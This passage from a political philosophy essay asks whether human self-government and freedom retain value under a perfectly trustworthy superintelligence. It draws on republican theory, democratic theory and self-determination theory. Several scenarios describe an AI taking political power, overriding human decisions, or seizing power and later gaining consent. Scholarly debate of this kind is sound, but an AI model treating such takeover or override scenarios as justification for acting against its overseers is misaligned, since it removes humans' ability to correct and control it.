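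Their account explains, without using the idea of domination, why the kindly master's slave is unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), an entry by Carter, describes two parts of it. First, freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to a person. A slave may be able to insult his master or visit the market, but not to insult his master and then visit the market. Second, freedom depends on how likely other people are to stop a person from acting. Even kindly masters change their minds, so their slaves face a higher risk of interference than free people do.

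Suppose a woman wants to publish an attack on whoever has power over her. A harsh master would stop her with probability 0.9 and a kindly one with probability 0.05. The probability is zero if she has no master, or if she lives under an AI that is certain to let her publish. On Carter and Kramer's account, she is equally free to publish in the last two cases, because the probability of interference is the same. Carter claims that being subject to arbitrary power always raises that probability "as a matter of empirical fact", other things being equal. This is plausible of every master who has ever lived, but a trustworthy AI is an imaginary exception, because its power over her doesn't make interference any more likely.

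However, an AI that never harms people might still interfere with them. It might stop a man from releasing a virus or driving drunk. Carter and Kramer would count this as a loss of freedom, just as if the police had done it. So on their view, a trustworthy AI leaves people completely free only where it is certain not to interfere.

The philosophers Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson also prefer to measure freedom by probability, concluding that people are free to the extent that nobody is likely to interfere with them. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes their example of a couple who want to paint their house white in a city that prohibits it. The ban affects the couple's freedom well before a constable knocks at the door, so actual interference seems too narrow a test. Mere possibility is too broad, because it is premature to be afraid whenever a constable might conceivably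 turn up.

Lazar (2022) takes the same side in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, an essay on governing by algorithm. He defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. He rejects the republican definition partly because nobody could remove every possibility of domination, and trying to would be undesirable. He also thinks the word "domination" covers several different complaints that are easier to understand separately. On his definition, a trustworthy AI that stopped the drunk driver would not even reduce the driver's liberty, because the interference would not be wrongful.

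But Lazar treats equality between people and a community's ability to shape its own life as separate values, and he rejects the idea that competence alone gives anyone the right to govern. He thinks good enough results can justify setting these values aside, but that something is still lost, even when power is used well. So someone can agree with Carter about freedom and still think the wish for human control is more than distrust of AI.

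### The republican reply

Pettit replies that the complaint is about a person's standing in relation to someone else, and that risk is an additional matter. In his view, the possibility that a stranger will one day acquire power over you should worry you only as much as it is likely. But someone who already has that power can interfere now. You then have two complaints, one about how likely interference is and one about being under their power. The second stays the same however unlikely interference becomes.

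Republicans also take probability into account. *Preserving Republican Freedom* accepts that nobody can prevent all interference, and argues for protections that make non-interference as probable as possible in each situation where someone has the power to interfere. The disagreement is over whether anything is still wrong once interference is as unlikely as it can be.

A common republican example is a wife with a kind husband, in a society that lets husbands frustrate their wives' choices. She is under his power whether he likes it or not, and employers may refuse to hire her because of it. But their refusal is an effect of domination, and a comparison of cases with equal outcomes has to leave such effects out. That leaves only the husband's unused power and whatever is bad about it.

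Republicans then have to explain why the same reasoning does not make everybody unfree all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of walking down a street where someone could conceivably stab you. Republicans have replied that you are free if nobody could do so with impunity. Yet some stabbings happen even where the police catch every attacker. And a large enough group could always get together and overpower any one person. Pettit answers that a group has power over someone only if its members know they have it, so a crowd of strangers who might one day combine does not yet dominate anyone. This answer does not show that people would be free under a superintelligence, which would be a single agent that knew what it could do.

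Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett proposed another solution in 2019. They judge whether someone is free by considering what would change if everyone learned that the person with power over them was not the sort to interfere. Where people expect husbands to control their wives, the wife of a benevolent husband is unfree, because this knowledge would change a lot. Employers might now offer her a job, for example. She is free if people already expect husbands to leave their wives alone, since learning that hers is benevolent would change nothing.

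For a superintelligence, the test's answer depends on when it is applied. Before people knew that the AI was trustworthy, finding out would change almost everything. But people who live under a trustworthy AI already know, so an announcement would make no difference, and by this test they seem to be free. Critics argue that the test really checks only whether interference is unlikely, and republicans were trying to avoid defining freedom that way. They describe a wife who is terminally ill and deeply depressed, and has no wish to leave the house. Everyone knows this, so learning that her husband would never lock her in would change nothing. But he still could, so by republican standards he dominates her. A contented population under a superintelligence would be in a similar position.

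The eyeball test raises the same problem, since people who know for certain that an AI will treat them well have no good reason to fear it. Pettit would say this is the wrong sort of security, because it comes from the AI's goodwill. But he counts a rich man's fear of being shunned as security for the man's neighbours, and that fear also works by affecting what the rich man wants to do. Why should that fear count when an AI's permanent and publicly known goodwill does not?

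A republican's best answer seems to be that the neighbours themselves would do the shunning, so they have some control over the rich man, whereas people have none over the AI. This makes domination a matter of who controls whom, so the complaint cannot be reduced to distrust. Someone could be completely certain of how the AI will behave and still object that nobody else has any say in it.

Much of the evidence that unused power is worth objecting to comes from the example of the kindly master, but that example includes a lot besides unused power. Slavery also involves laws, contempt from other people and the risk of being sold. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Goldwater goes further and argues that a slave owner who does not interfere is impossible. A prison cell interferes with a prisoner who never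 touches the walls, because it closes off options all the time, and he thinks being a slave closes off options in the same way. If so, the example does not show that people can be unfree without interference. A superintelligence that had not closed off any options would be unlike both the cell and the slave owner.

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that if the mere ability to interfere were enough for domination, the concept would be too broad to describe what is wrong with actual societies, where domination is part of how people live together. Pettit thinks even an opportunistic mugger can dominate his victim. If domination instead requires a social structure, a superintelligence might dominate people only once their institutions had been arranged around it.

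Harbour's *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's response to Carter and Kramer leaves him with an awkward choice, and that one option is to concede that domination does not limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. On that view, domination by a trustworthy AI would not limit the freedom of anyone who welcomed its rule.

Niko Kolodny, the philosopher Pettit is answering, thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. He thinks the real complaint is about being another person's inferior. He applies this only to relations between individual human beings, and thinks it is a mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as a state. If he is right, it is doubtful that a superintelligence could make anyone inferior in this sense, any more than a state could. Pettit replies that slaves complain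 mainly about the master's power and only secondarily about rank. The argument about AI depends on Pettit being right, because an AI's power over people is much easier to establish than its place in their social hierarchy.

### Luck and the parallel with God

Luck thinks that if Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for us, we can decide against building one without calculating the risks. Similarly, people would not need to know the chance of a plane crash to stay at home if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days. They board planes despite the small chance of a crash because they will normally arrive safely.

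Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. Philosophers have thought about a being far superior to humans for more than a thousand years. Pettit also once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he describes. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being knows which action is best and has no irrational impulses, so it always does what is best. It could intervene in the world, even if it never does.

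Each of Sparrow's points then also applies to God. God's goodness does not give us control over what God does. God might consult us before flooding the world, but we could not overthrow God if we disliked the decision. God cannot have immoral desires, yet believers usually still consider God an agent. Nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's argument is sound, we should want God not to exist. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like to.

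Luck's argument shows that the republican position has an uncomfortable consequence, though a republican could accept it. How uncomfortable it is depends on what one already feels about God. There is also a practical difference between God and a superintelligence, since people would be choosing to create the superintelligence and put themselves in its power, whereas nobody decides whether God exists.

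Luck himself avoids the argument's conclusion by rejecting its first step, that we should want to be free, at least if that means as free as possible. He describes two futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to develop technologies that transform people. Despite the AI's efforts, people become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops the attack.

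The second AI dominates people, and Luck thinks its future is clearly better. He concludes that we should want to be optimally free, meaning as free as we can be while something could still interfere for the right reasons. The AI would have to count the loss of freedom as a reason against interfering each time. It should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, for instance, but not from scolding a child slightly too harshly.

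Luck finds support in the work of Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents dominate their children and should be able to. Removing parents' power to interfere would also remove much of the care and intimacy that children need, so parents should aim to dominate them as little as possible. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

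Republicans can largely answer the alien story. The aliens in the first future suffer domination too, and far worse, so someone who opposes domination has an obvious reason to prefer the second. Conquering other civilisations is also not one of Pettit's basic liberties, since he requires that everyone be able to enjoy those together. Republicans object to the rest of the AI's power, which covers everything people do. Luck compares an AI that can never act against us with one that can do so whenever doing so is right. A republican would prefer a third kind, which could stop atrocities and do nothing else, though it is hard to see how people would hold a superintelligence to that limit.

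Luck's argument also leaves open whether domination is bad in itself, because the two futures have very different results. Suppose domination lowers a future's value by 5 points on the earlier scale of 0 to 100, and the AI's power has only one other effect, which is to prevent an atrocity that would turn a good future into a failed one. The power is then worth having if the chance of people committing the atrocity is above 5%. If that chance is zero, as in an equal-outcomes comparison, the 5 points are lost with no gain. Luck grants that domination reduces freedom, so his view is that better results can outweigh the residue, and he never denies that the residue exists.

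He does not claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he isn't particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. But he thinks it would be suspect to wish that no advanced, benevolent alien civilisation existed anywhere, just because it could interfere with us if it wanted to.

In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, a short reply in the same journal, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. The extra problem in the second case goes away if the AI is trustworthy, because people then know what they are dealing with. Only their objection to the first case matters here, since understanding a powerful agent does not by itself give people control over it.

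### What each side has to accept

Republicans have to accept that people can lose something important even if nobody ever feels the loss and no event turns out differently. They also have to say that the loss occurs as soon as there is a superintelligence nobody can control, even if it chooses to leave every decision to humans. Sparrow allows that people might, in some circumstances, be right to agree to become an AI's pets, so even he accepts that the loss might be outweighed.

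People who measure freedom by probability must accept that a slave with the same options as everyone else is just as free as they are if his master is certain never to interfere. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer also accept that democracy promotes freedom better than fascism only as a matter of fact, not by its nature. Luck avoids saying that the slave is free, but in his preferred future a single agent decides how much freedom is enough, and nobody can appeal that decision.

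Even if the republicans are right, their argument only partly supports self-authorship. It does not count against an AI that chose humanity's course while people kept the power to overrule or dismiss it. It also counts against human rulers as much as against machines. A woman under an unaccountable human government has a master too, and putting humans in charge of the future would not make her free unless she and her fellow citizens had some control over those humans.

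## Does self-government still matter if someone else would govern better?

Two long-running debates in political philosophy come close to the equal-outcomes comparison. Democratic theorists ask why citizens should share power equally if a few experts would make better laws, and theorists of national self-determination ask why a people should govern itself if a foreign state would govern it justly. In both, many philosophers grant that the other ruler would do at least as well, then ask what would still be wrong with its rule. Most of them had human rulers in mind, so their answers may depend on facts about humans that would not be true of an AI.

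### If only results matter

Instrumentalists think democracy is worth having only for what it produces. The philosopher Richard Arneson, a leading instrumentalist, holds that democracy is legitimate when, and only when, it leads to better results over time than any feasible alternative. He thinks nobody has a basic right to a share of political power. He regards a vote as a small amount of power over other people, which is justified only if people having it leads to better results.

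Instrumentalists have rarely had to give up democracy, because there are good reasons to doubt that experts would govern better. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that rule by guardians requires more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has ever shown. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a large and varied group of people reasons better than individual experts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge Dahl thought unattainable, and that Landemore's argument assumes minds of roughly the same kind. Both arguments might therefore count against rule by human experts but not against rule by an AI.

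In *The Perfect Politician*, Theodore Lechterman imagines such a ruler, the algocrat. It has read everything anyone has digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It considers citizens' preferences but decides which of them deserve weight. An instrumentalist can object that real AI systems are biased and vulnerable to hacking. But Lechterman argues that if engineers solved these problems, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to hand over political decisions. He thinks some popular non-instrumental defences of democracy also face difficulties, so the leading theories may imply that democracy will become obsolete.

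Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans, 31% of Britons and over 75% of Chinese respondents. But someone might give that answer because they dislike politicians, without having any view on the value of self-government.

How soon an instrumentalist must accept government by an AI depends on what counts as a result. If Mill was right that a good despot makes people passive, that passivity is a bad result, and the AI's better laws would have to outweigh it. Arneson's instrumentalism therefore allows reasons for human control other than distrust of AI, but none that would remain if the AI's rule had better results overall.

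*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to summarise public opinion or stand in for individual voters. In one project, Generative Social Choice, an LLM wrote statements meant to represent people's opinions, and 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". If LLMs could predict citizens' opinions perfectly, a country could abolish elections and still get exactly the laws its citizens would have voted for.

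An instrumentalist would see no loss in this if nothing else changed. Lechterman describes an objection from people who value deliberation, that citizens find out what they want partly by arguing with one another. A machine that read their preferences from their shopping and browsing would pick up impulses that a debate might have corrected. But a good enough machine could predict what people would conclude after the debate, so the objection applies only to crude predictions. Lazar and Manuali go further, arguing that some parts of the democratic process are valuable apart from their results and that LLMs should not automate them.

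*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) draws the same distinction in the debate over who should choose the values that developers build into AI. Leaving the choice to experts could have bad consequences, such as greater inequality, but it could also impose values on people, which may be wrong whatever the consequences. The paper adds that supporters of democratic approaches don't always make clear which kind of objection they are raising. A trustworthy AI would remove most objections based on consequences, so the objections that matter here are those that don't depend on them.

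### Does knowing best give anyone the right to rule?

The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from "she knows best" to "she is entitled to rule" the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but that does not entitle her to make him eat it. Likewise, even if an AI would govern better than people do, it does not follow that it is entitled to govern them.

Making the AI trustworthy does not answer this point, because it only makes the AI a better expert. But the point shows only that the case for AI rule needs a further premise, which someone might be able to supply. As Thomas Mulligan describes it, Estlund thinks experts cannot supply that premise. Estlund accepts that epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly, might produce better results than democracy. But he thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens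 could accept, and that epistocracy does not have one. Mulligan replies that this standard would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system.

People can reasonably disagree about which humans are experts and whether their backgrounds bias them. Nobody could raise these doubts about an AI that everyone knew to be trustworthy. Someone could still object that she did not want it to rule her, even while admitting that it would rule well. Estlund's standard was supposed to determine whether such an objection is reasonable.

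Another view, defended in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), is that legitimacy comes from relative equals granting authority conditionally and being able to take it back. Authorisation of a superintelligence might become unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement. People might also lose self-respect if they stopped seeing themselves as a source of valid claims. A trustworthy AI could promise to step down when asked, but people who knew it was right would seldom have a reason to ask. The loss of self-respect would still be a harm, and like Mill's worry about passivity, it does not depend on distrusting the AI.

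Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, challenges his own side. Adults usually have a right to make their own choices, even when someone else would choose better for them. Yet parents may stop a small child from drinking bleach. Estlund suggests that the right gives way when a person's competence falls below some threshold and interfering would prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. A gap in competence is probably not enough on its own, since a sensible woman keeps the right to run her life even if her neighbor is more sensible.

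Perhaps a right to an equal share of political power has similar limits, and voters could lose it if they were bad enough at governing and someone else was good enough. Politics is a harder case for democrats than private life, because voters' mistakes affect other people. Estlund does not think the challenge defeats democracy, but he insists that democrats have to answer it, even if their defence of democracy does not depend on competence.

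A limit of this kind works differently from the residue *r*, which only raises the standard an AI has to meet. Suppose people have a right to govern themselves as long as their own chance of reaching a good future is at least 0.60. If their chance is 0.70, as in the earlier example, they may refuse even an AI whose chance is 0.99. If their chance fell to 0.40, they could lose their right to self-government to an AI that would do much better. But having a right to refuse the AI is not a reason to refuse it, just as people have a right to turn down good medical treatment but are often foolish to do so.

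Estlund also considers why democratic laws might be acceptable when other laws are not. People in a democracy still have power over each other, but that power is symmetrical, because nobody has legal power over someone who lacks the same power over them. Rule by AI could fully meet the literal condition, since no human would have legal power over any other and the AI might not count as a person. If the AI does count, the arrangement would be extremely asymmetrical, because it would have legal power over everyone else and nobody would have the same power over it.

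### Being ranked below other people

Kolodny objects to masters because they make other people their inferiors, and he defends democracy on the same basis. Giving some people more political power than others puts the rest below them, and equal voting rights help prevent this.

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), the political theorist Anna Stilz describes several similar arguments. Jeremy Waldron holds that each person has a particular view of justice that deserves consideration. Charles Beitz stresses that people have an interest in being recognised as equals. Thomas Christiano argues that justice must be seen to be done, since someone whose opinion counts for nothing may reasonably suspect that her interests count for less. That suspicion is a form of distrust, and a trustworthy AI would remove it. The separate insult of being treated as a second-class citizen may remain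 even when her interests are safe.

Lechterman doubts that rule by an algocrat would be insulting. Nobody would dispute that it was cleverer than they were, and it would not live among people as a member of their society, expecting privileges. Since Kolodny's objection covers only relations between human beings, AI rule might even be an improvement by his standard. Presidents, legislators and rich donors have more influence than ordinary voters, whereas under an AI all humans would be equal in having no political power.

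The objection returns if the AI is more like a person. Adelstein's case for handing over power depends partly on AIs being virtuous, and on digital minds having interests that entitle them to a share of power. If AIs are members of society, it makes sense to ask whether humans rank below them. A supporter of AI rule may therefore face a trade-off, because the more an AI resembles a tool, the weaker the objection about rank, but the harder it is to argue that excluding AIs from power would wrong them.

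Being worse at something does not in itself make anyone inferior in Kolodny's sense. Chess players regularly lose to computers without becoming their social inferiors, but those computers don't decide where the players live or which laws they obey. It is unclear whether an AI with that power would count as someone people could be socially inferior to, or only as a thing. Until that is settled, Kolodny's objection gives only weak support to the idea that human control matters for reasons other than distrust of AI.

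### Decisions that people should make for themselves

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. Someone who wants to avoid poisoning herself will do better by following the drug regulator's rules than by testing medicines at home. Such authority can vary from person to person. Raz once suggested that a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety.

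A trustworthy AI would know more than the pharmacologist too, so people would do better by following it on nearly every subject. Raz's account requires that people be able to assess the AI's track record, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* questions whether they could do this for a superintelligence. But people who fully know that the AI is trustworthy already have any assurance a track record could give them.

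Raz also sets an independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where it is better to do what reason recommends than to decide for oneself. Marriage seems to fail this condition. A matchmaker with a perfect record would be worth listening to, but most people would not think she had the right to order anyone to marry. Her skill makes no difference, because the condition depends on the kind of decision, and the same is true of an AI's skill. If any decisions about humanity's future are like marriage in this way, part of the reason for keeping control of them has nothing to do with distrust.

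Much of what governments do is not of this kind. Everyone needs to drive on the same side of the road, but it hardly matters who chose the side. The same probably goes for flood defences, vaccination schedules and bank reserves. The decisions that people more plausibly should make for themselves are whether two peoples should form one country, how far parents should alter their children's genes, and whether humanity should spread beyond Earth. If these are the only ones, an AI could run most of government without violating the independence condition.

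Moving from individuals to groups also raises a problem. Someone who chooses a husband makes that choice herself, but someone who votes on whether to settle other planets has only a tiny share in the decision, and she may lose. Estlund raises this problem for collective self-rule in general, arguing that even if a people were a genuine agent that governed itself, its individual members would not be governing themselves. He compares the hope of showing that democracy prevents people from being ruled against their will to a search for the Holy Grail.

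Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot convincingly explain democratic authority. Even if this is right, the independence condition still protects individuals' choices from a ruler who would choose better. The condition would protect humanity's choices as well only if it mattered that people decide some things together, even though none of them decides alone.

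### A people's moral record

Donahue (2025) focuses on collective decisions in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*. He argues that the most popular objections to rule by human experts do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, alone or together. He still rejects AI rule because it would not give a people adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. Individuals could still be brave or generous, but they would lack the chance to do right as a people.

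Britain's abolition of its slave trade seems to be the sort of achievement he has in mind. Campaigners formed a national committee in 1787, organised petitions and boycotts of slave-grown sugar, and persuaded Parliament to end the trade in 1807. An AI ruler would presumably have ended it at once, which would have been a better result but not the British people's own achievement. What they did has the same constitutive value as solving the crossword, but for a whole society.

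Donahue's objection still applies if the AI is trustworthy, more clearly than Kolodny's does. It does not depend on whether the AI is a person, and making the AI wiser and kinder does not answer it. A better ruler may even leave people with fewer chances for moral achievement, because it fixes more problems before they can.

The abolition example also shows why the objection is troubling. British ships carried hundreds of thousands of enslaved people across the Atlantic between 1787 and 1807. None of them had reason to accept this so that the British could reform themselves. A people's moral record therefore cannot justify leaving a grave injustice in place. It is a better reason for letting people deal with problems that mainly harm those making the decision.

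A record can also be shameful, since the freedom to do right together includes the freedom to do wrong. Donahue's objection is about opportunity, so he can say that the chance of achievement matters even if people waste it. But it is harder to see why a people would be better off with a shameful record than with none.

Handing over power might itself be a moral achievement. If people worked hard to build a trustworthy AI, then gave it power because they saw that they were failing the poor, animals, or future generations, that would compare well with most of what nations have done. But their descendants would only inherit the result, and would need decisions of their own to make in order to have their own moral record.

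How much AI rule Donahue's objection rules out depends on what counts as an adequate opportunity for meaningful achievement. An AI could control epidemics and prevent wars while leaving people to decide how to treat animals, refugees or prisoners. If that would be enough, the objection is a reason to limit a handover, much as Mill's argument is a reason for a good AI to give back much of its power.

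### Would just colonial rule have been acceptable?

Most people now think colonised peoples were right to demand independence. The simplest explanation is that colonial powers treated them terribly. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold of Belgium ran as his private property, officials took families hostage to force men to collect rubber. Stilz reports that up to half the inhabitants had died by the end of Leopold's rule.

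She points out that this explanation implies a reformed empire might have been acceptable, and that some reformers believed this. In 1934, a French critic of forced labour wrote that he wanted to purify colonisation because he accepted its justice in general. The League of Nations had already set up a commission to check whether the rulers of certain colonies governed in the inhabitants' interests. If such efforts had succeeded, would the colonised have had any complaint left?

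Margalit and Raz (1990) argue in *National Self-Determination* that the case for self-government holds only if it serves the well-being of the people concerned. They write about "encompassing groups", whose shared culture shapes their members' tastes and opportunities, and whose members regard belonging as an important part of who they are. Members do better when their group flourishes and others respect it. Self-government is valuable because it often protects a group from persecution, contempt and neglect.

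They consider an argument that self-government has value of its own. People need to express their membership of a group in public, politics is an important part of public life, and so the group needs a government of its own. Margalit and Raz accept that having the option of taking part in politics is valuable in itself. But people can take part in a state that several groups share, and fight for their own group's interests there. They add that politics is optional in normal times, and that a person can ignore it without leading a worse life. (They make an exception for moral crises, such as the rise of Nazism in Germany.)

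Margalit and Raz give many groups a right to decide for themselves whether to become independent, and the decision binds others even if it is mistaken. This is less of a defence of self-authorship than it might seem, because they say that an impartial tribunal would have been "a far superior solution" but that no international machinery can enforce its rulings. A trustworthy AI with enough power could fill this gap. Strikingly, although the independence condition is also Raz's, he does not claim here that it is more important for a nation to decide on its independence itself than to decide correctly. The tribunal might still rule in favour of self-government, and it would decide who should govern without governing anyone itself.

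Margalit and Raz also give a lot of weight to how people feel. A group that wrongly believes it is being persecuted can suffer many of the same harms as one that is. Correcting the belief would help but is not always possible. A trustworthy AI would have to take such feelings into account. If its rule made people feel humiliated or not at home in their own society, that would be a reason for it to leave them in charge. The reason would last only as long as the feelings did, and a generation that had grown up under the AI might not have them.

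The value Margalit and Raz see in having the option to take part in politics would remain. People in a state shared by several nations can still contest elections and fight for causes. An AI that made every political decision would take that option away from everyone. So even Margalit and Raz have a non-instrumental reason to object to complete AI rule, though it concerns what individuals can do with their lives, not who chooses humanity's course.

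### Making a state and benefiting from one

Stilz thinks the instrumental view treats citizens only as "takers", who benefit from institutions, when they are also "makers" of them. She asks readers to imagine that in 2011, when Libyans rose against the dictator Muammar Qaddafi, France had overthrown him and annexed the country. France then governs Libya justly and gives Libyans the same votes and other rights as French citizens. An instrumentalist has no objection to this. Neither does someone who thinks justice requires equal votes, since Libyans have them.

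Stilz thinks that the annexation is still wrong. A joint referendum of France and Libya that passed on the votes of people in France would not justify it, because Libya as a whole would have had no say, even though every individual did. She compares this to Ireland, which elected members of the British Parliament throughout the nineteenth century, and Algeria, where France gave adults full citizenship in the 1950s. Many Irish people and Algerians wanted independence anyway, and Stilz notes that popular opinion at the time saw their causes as just.

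Her explanation is that a state is something its citizens do together when they obey its laws, pay taxes and vote. If the state protects their basic rights and most of them support it willingly, it is their common creation, and it has a value for them that no replacement would have. If Argentina annexed Brazil and applied its own laws, a tourist in Brazil would lose little, since a tourist just needs some legal system, but many Brazilians would lose something they had made.

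Some people don't see their state this way. Albert Einstein reportedly compared allegiance to a government to a relationship with a life insurance company. Stilz accepts that if most people were like Einstein, the objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker. She believes most people would protest strongly against even a benevolent annexation, but says this is an empirical question. Her claim about what is worth wanting therefore depends on a prediction about what people want, because a shared project has this sort of value only for people who care about it.

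Stilz comes closest to comparing equal outcomes in an example from university life. If a dean overruled her department's choice of whom to hire, she would feel disrespected even if the dean appointed the candidate she had wanted. But a dean is another person with a higher rank, so Kolodny's explanation fits this case as well as hers does. A better test would replace the dean with a machine that everyone knew picked the best candidates. No person would be using a higher rank to overrule the department, but its members would no longer be making the hiring decision together. If that still seems like a loss, it supports Stilz's explanation.

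Whether her theory counts against AI rule depends on how the AI came to power. An AI that took over as France does in her example would wrong people, however well it governed. But she does not require a state to be fully democratic, and thinks citizens can authentically support a less democratic one if they are free to form and express dissenting views. If people had set up an AI government themselves, still supported it willingly and could say so if they changed their minds, they might reasonably regard it as their own creation.

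Even a takeover might become acceptable in time. American plantation owners overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893 and the United States annexed the islands five years later, but when Hawaiians eventually voted on statehood, 93% were in favour. Stilz thinks that such willing support, under reasonably just government, removes any reason to restore independence. By the same reasoning, people would eventually have no grounds to object to an AI that seized power, ruled well and won their support without manipulating them.

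Lechterman thinks that an argument of this kind may survive if the others fail. People under a perfect AI ruler might feel alienated from a world that did not come from their own agency, even if it served their interests. But he says it is unclear how much this matters, and that many people might accept it in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice. Stilz also limits the argument, holding that the claims of a group that is alienated but otherwise well treated can justify at least moderate burdens but may not justify heavy ones. She adds that perhaps nobody should recognise a claim to self-determination that would lead to massive violations of human rights. Both views fit the hypothesis that self-government still has some value when someone else would govern better, but that better results can outweigh it.

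### Can a better ruler simply take over?

Someone who cares only about how well states perform need not approve of the annexation of Libya. In *Territorial Jurisdiction*, Anthony Taylor defends functionalism, the view that a state's right to its territory depends only on whether it does what morality requires of states. Critics of functionalism rely on what he calls ideal takeovers, in which one state takes over another's territory without violence and governs it justly.

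On a maximising version of functionalism, the right to govern a territory belongs to whoever would govern it most justly. A trustworthy AI would probably have that right everywhere. On a threshold version, any state that is just enough has a right to be left alone, even by a state that would govern more justly. It is hard to decide where to set the threshold, because a high one would leave many flawed but decent states unprotected and a low one would protect states that treat people very badly.

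Taylor proposes that states lose their protection by degrees, in proportion to the injustices they commit or threaten. A state might lose its right not to face economic sanctions while keeping its right not to face occupation. By the same reasoning, an AI could be allowed to stop a massacre but not to run the country afterwards. As with Estlund's limit on paternalism, the AI's superiority is not enough, because the existing rulers' conduct matters first. Human governments could then be entitled to keep power even if self-authorship had no value for its own sake.

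But if performance is all that matters, why should a better ruler have to wait for the existing one to do something wrong? One answer is that constant takeovers would be disruptive, though a trustworthy AI would need to take over only once. Another answer, close to Stilz's, is that people have an interest in running their own institutions.

Nationalists explain the wrong differently. David Miller, who criticizes Stilz's theory among others in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, holds that nations gain rights over land by transforming it materially and symbolically. If humanity has a claim of this kind, it covers the Earth, which people have farmed, built on and written about for thousands of years, but not distant galaxies. Adelstein's suggestion that humans keep the solar system and AIs take the rest would satisfy most of that claim.

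### Foreign rulers are people, and AIs may not be

The comparison between AI rule and foreign rule is weak in several ways. Foreign rulers are people with their own interests and usually a record. It is hard to imagine France annexing Libya without thinking of Libya's oil or of what France did in Algeria. Taylor discusses the philosopher Laura Valentini's suggestion that international law could forbid all takeovers simply because they are typically predatory and violent. He thinks philosophers still have to explain what would be wrong with a peaceful and just takeover. But if people's reactions to that imaginary case come partly from real takeovers, those reactions are poor evidence about a ruler with no interests that conflict with theirs.

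Past wrongs can justify refusing to be governed by those who committed them, even after the distrust has gone. Stilz compares colonised peoples to the wife of a former alcoholic who is now sober, loving and sincerely sorry. Even if she knows that he will not drink again, it is reasonable for her to leave. A new AI that had never harmed anyone would give people no such reason. Their position would be more like that of Scotland or Quebec, where many people want to govern themselves despite having no recent history of oppression. Stilz thinks that such claims count but are weaker than those of colonised peoples.

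Other differences make AI rule look worse. In Stilz's example, France gives the Libyans votes, so they lose their own state but join a larger public that governs itself. People under an AI that made all the decisions would have no such public to join. There would also be no human beings governing if an AI ruled everyone, whereas some still govern when one nation rules another.

The size of the group matters too. For Stilz, a people has a claim to govern itself only if its members already cooperate politically, through a state, a province or an organised independence movement. Margalit and Raz have in mind groups whose members share a culture and recognise one another as members. Libyans and Brazilians could meet these conditions. Humanity as a whole has no government and no single shared culture, so these theories support many separate claims to self-government better than they support humanity's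 claim to decide its own future. They might even permit an AI to take charge of problems that no country can solve alone, as long as it left each country to run its own affairs.

Humanity could still become a people in Stilz's sense, since she thinks peoples form by building institutions together and coming to value them. Climate change, pandemics and dangerous technology are among the main reasons countries have to build such institutions worldwide. If an AI handled these problems for everyone, countries would have much less reason to build them, and humanity might never become the political community whose right to govern itself was in question.

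## Can people set their distrust aside when they imagine a perfect AI?

The arguments that people lose something under a perfect ruler rely heavily on imagined cases. Many people still feel that something is wrong when they imagine a master who never interferes, France governing Libya justly, or a machine that always picks the best job candidate. Their reaction is evidence of something beyond distrust only if they have really accepted the terms of the case. A woman may agree to suppose that an AI is perfect and still feel uneasy because, at some level, she does not believe it. Her unease would then be distrust, even if she sincerely denied it.

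Philosophers have faced the same problem with another imaginary machine since the 1970s, and some have run experiments to find out what people are reacting to.

### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her experiences for the next two. She doesn't have to worry about abandoning anyone, because other people can plug in too. In a 1989 version, people plug in for life, and the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy". So Nozick, too, was asking readers to assume that something very powerful meant well.

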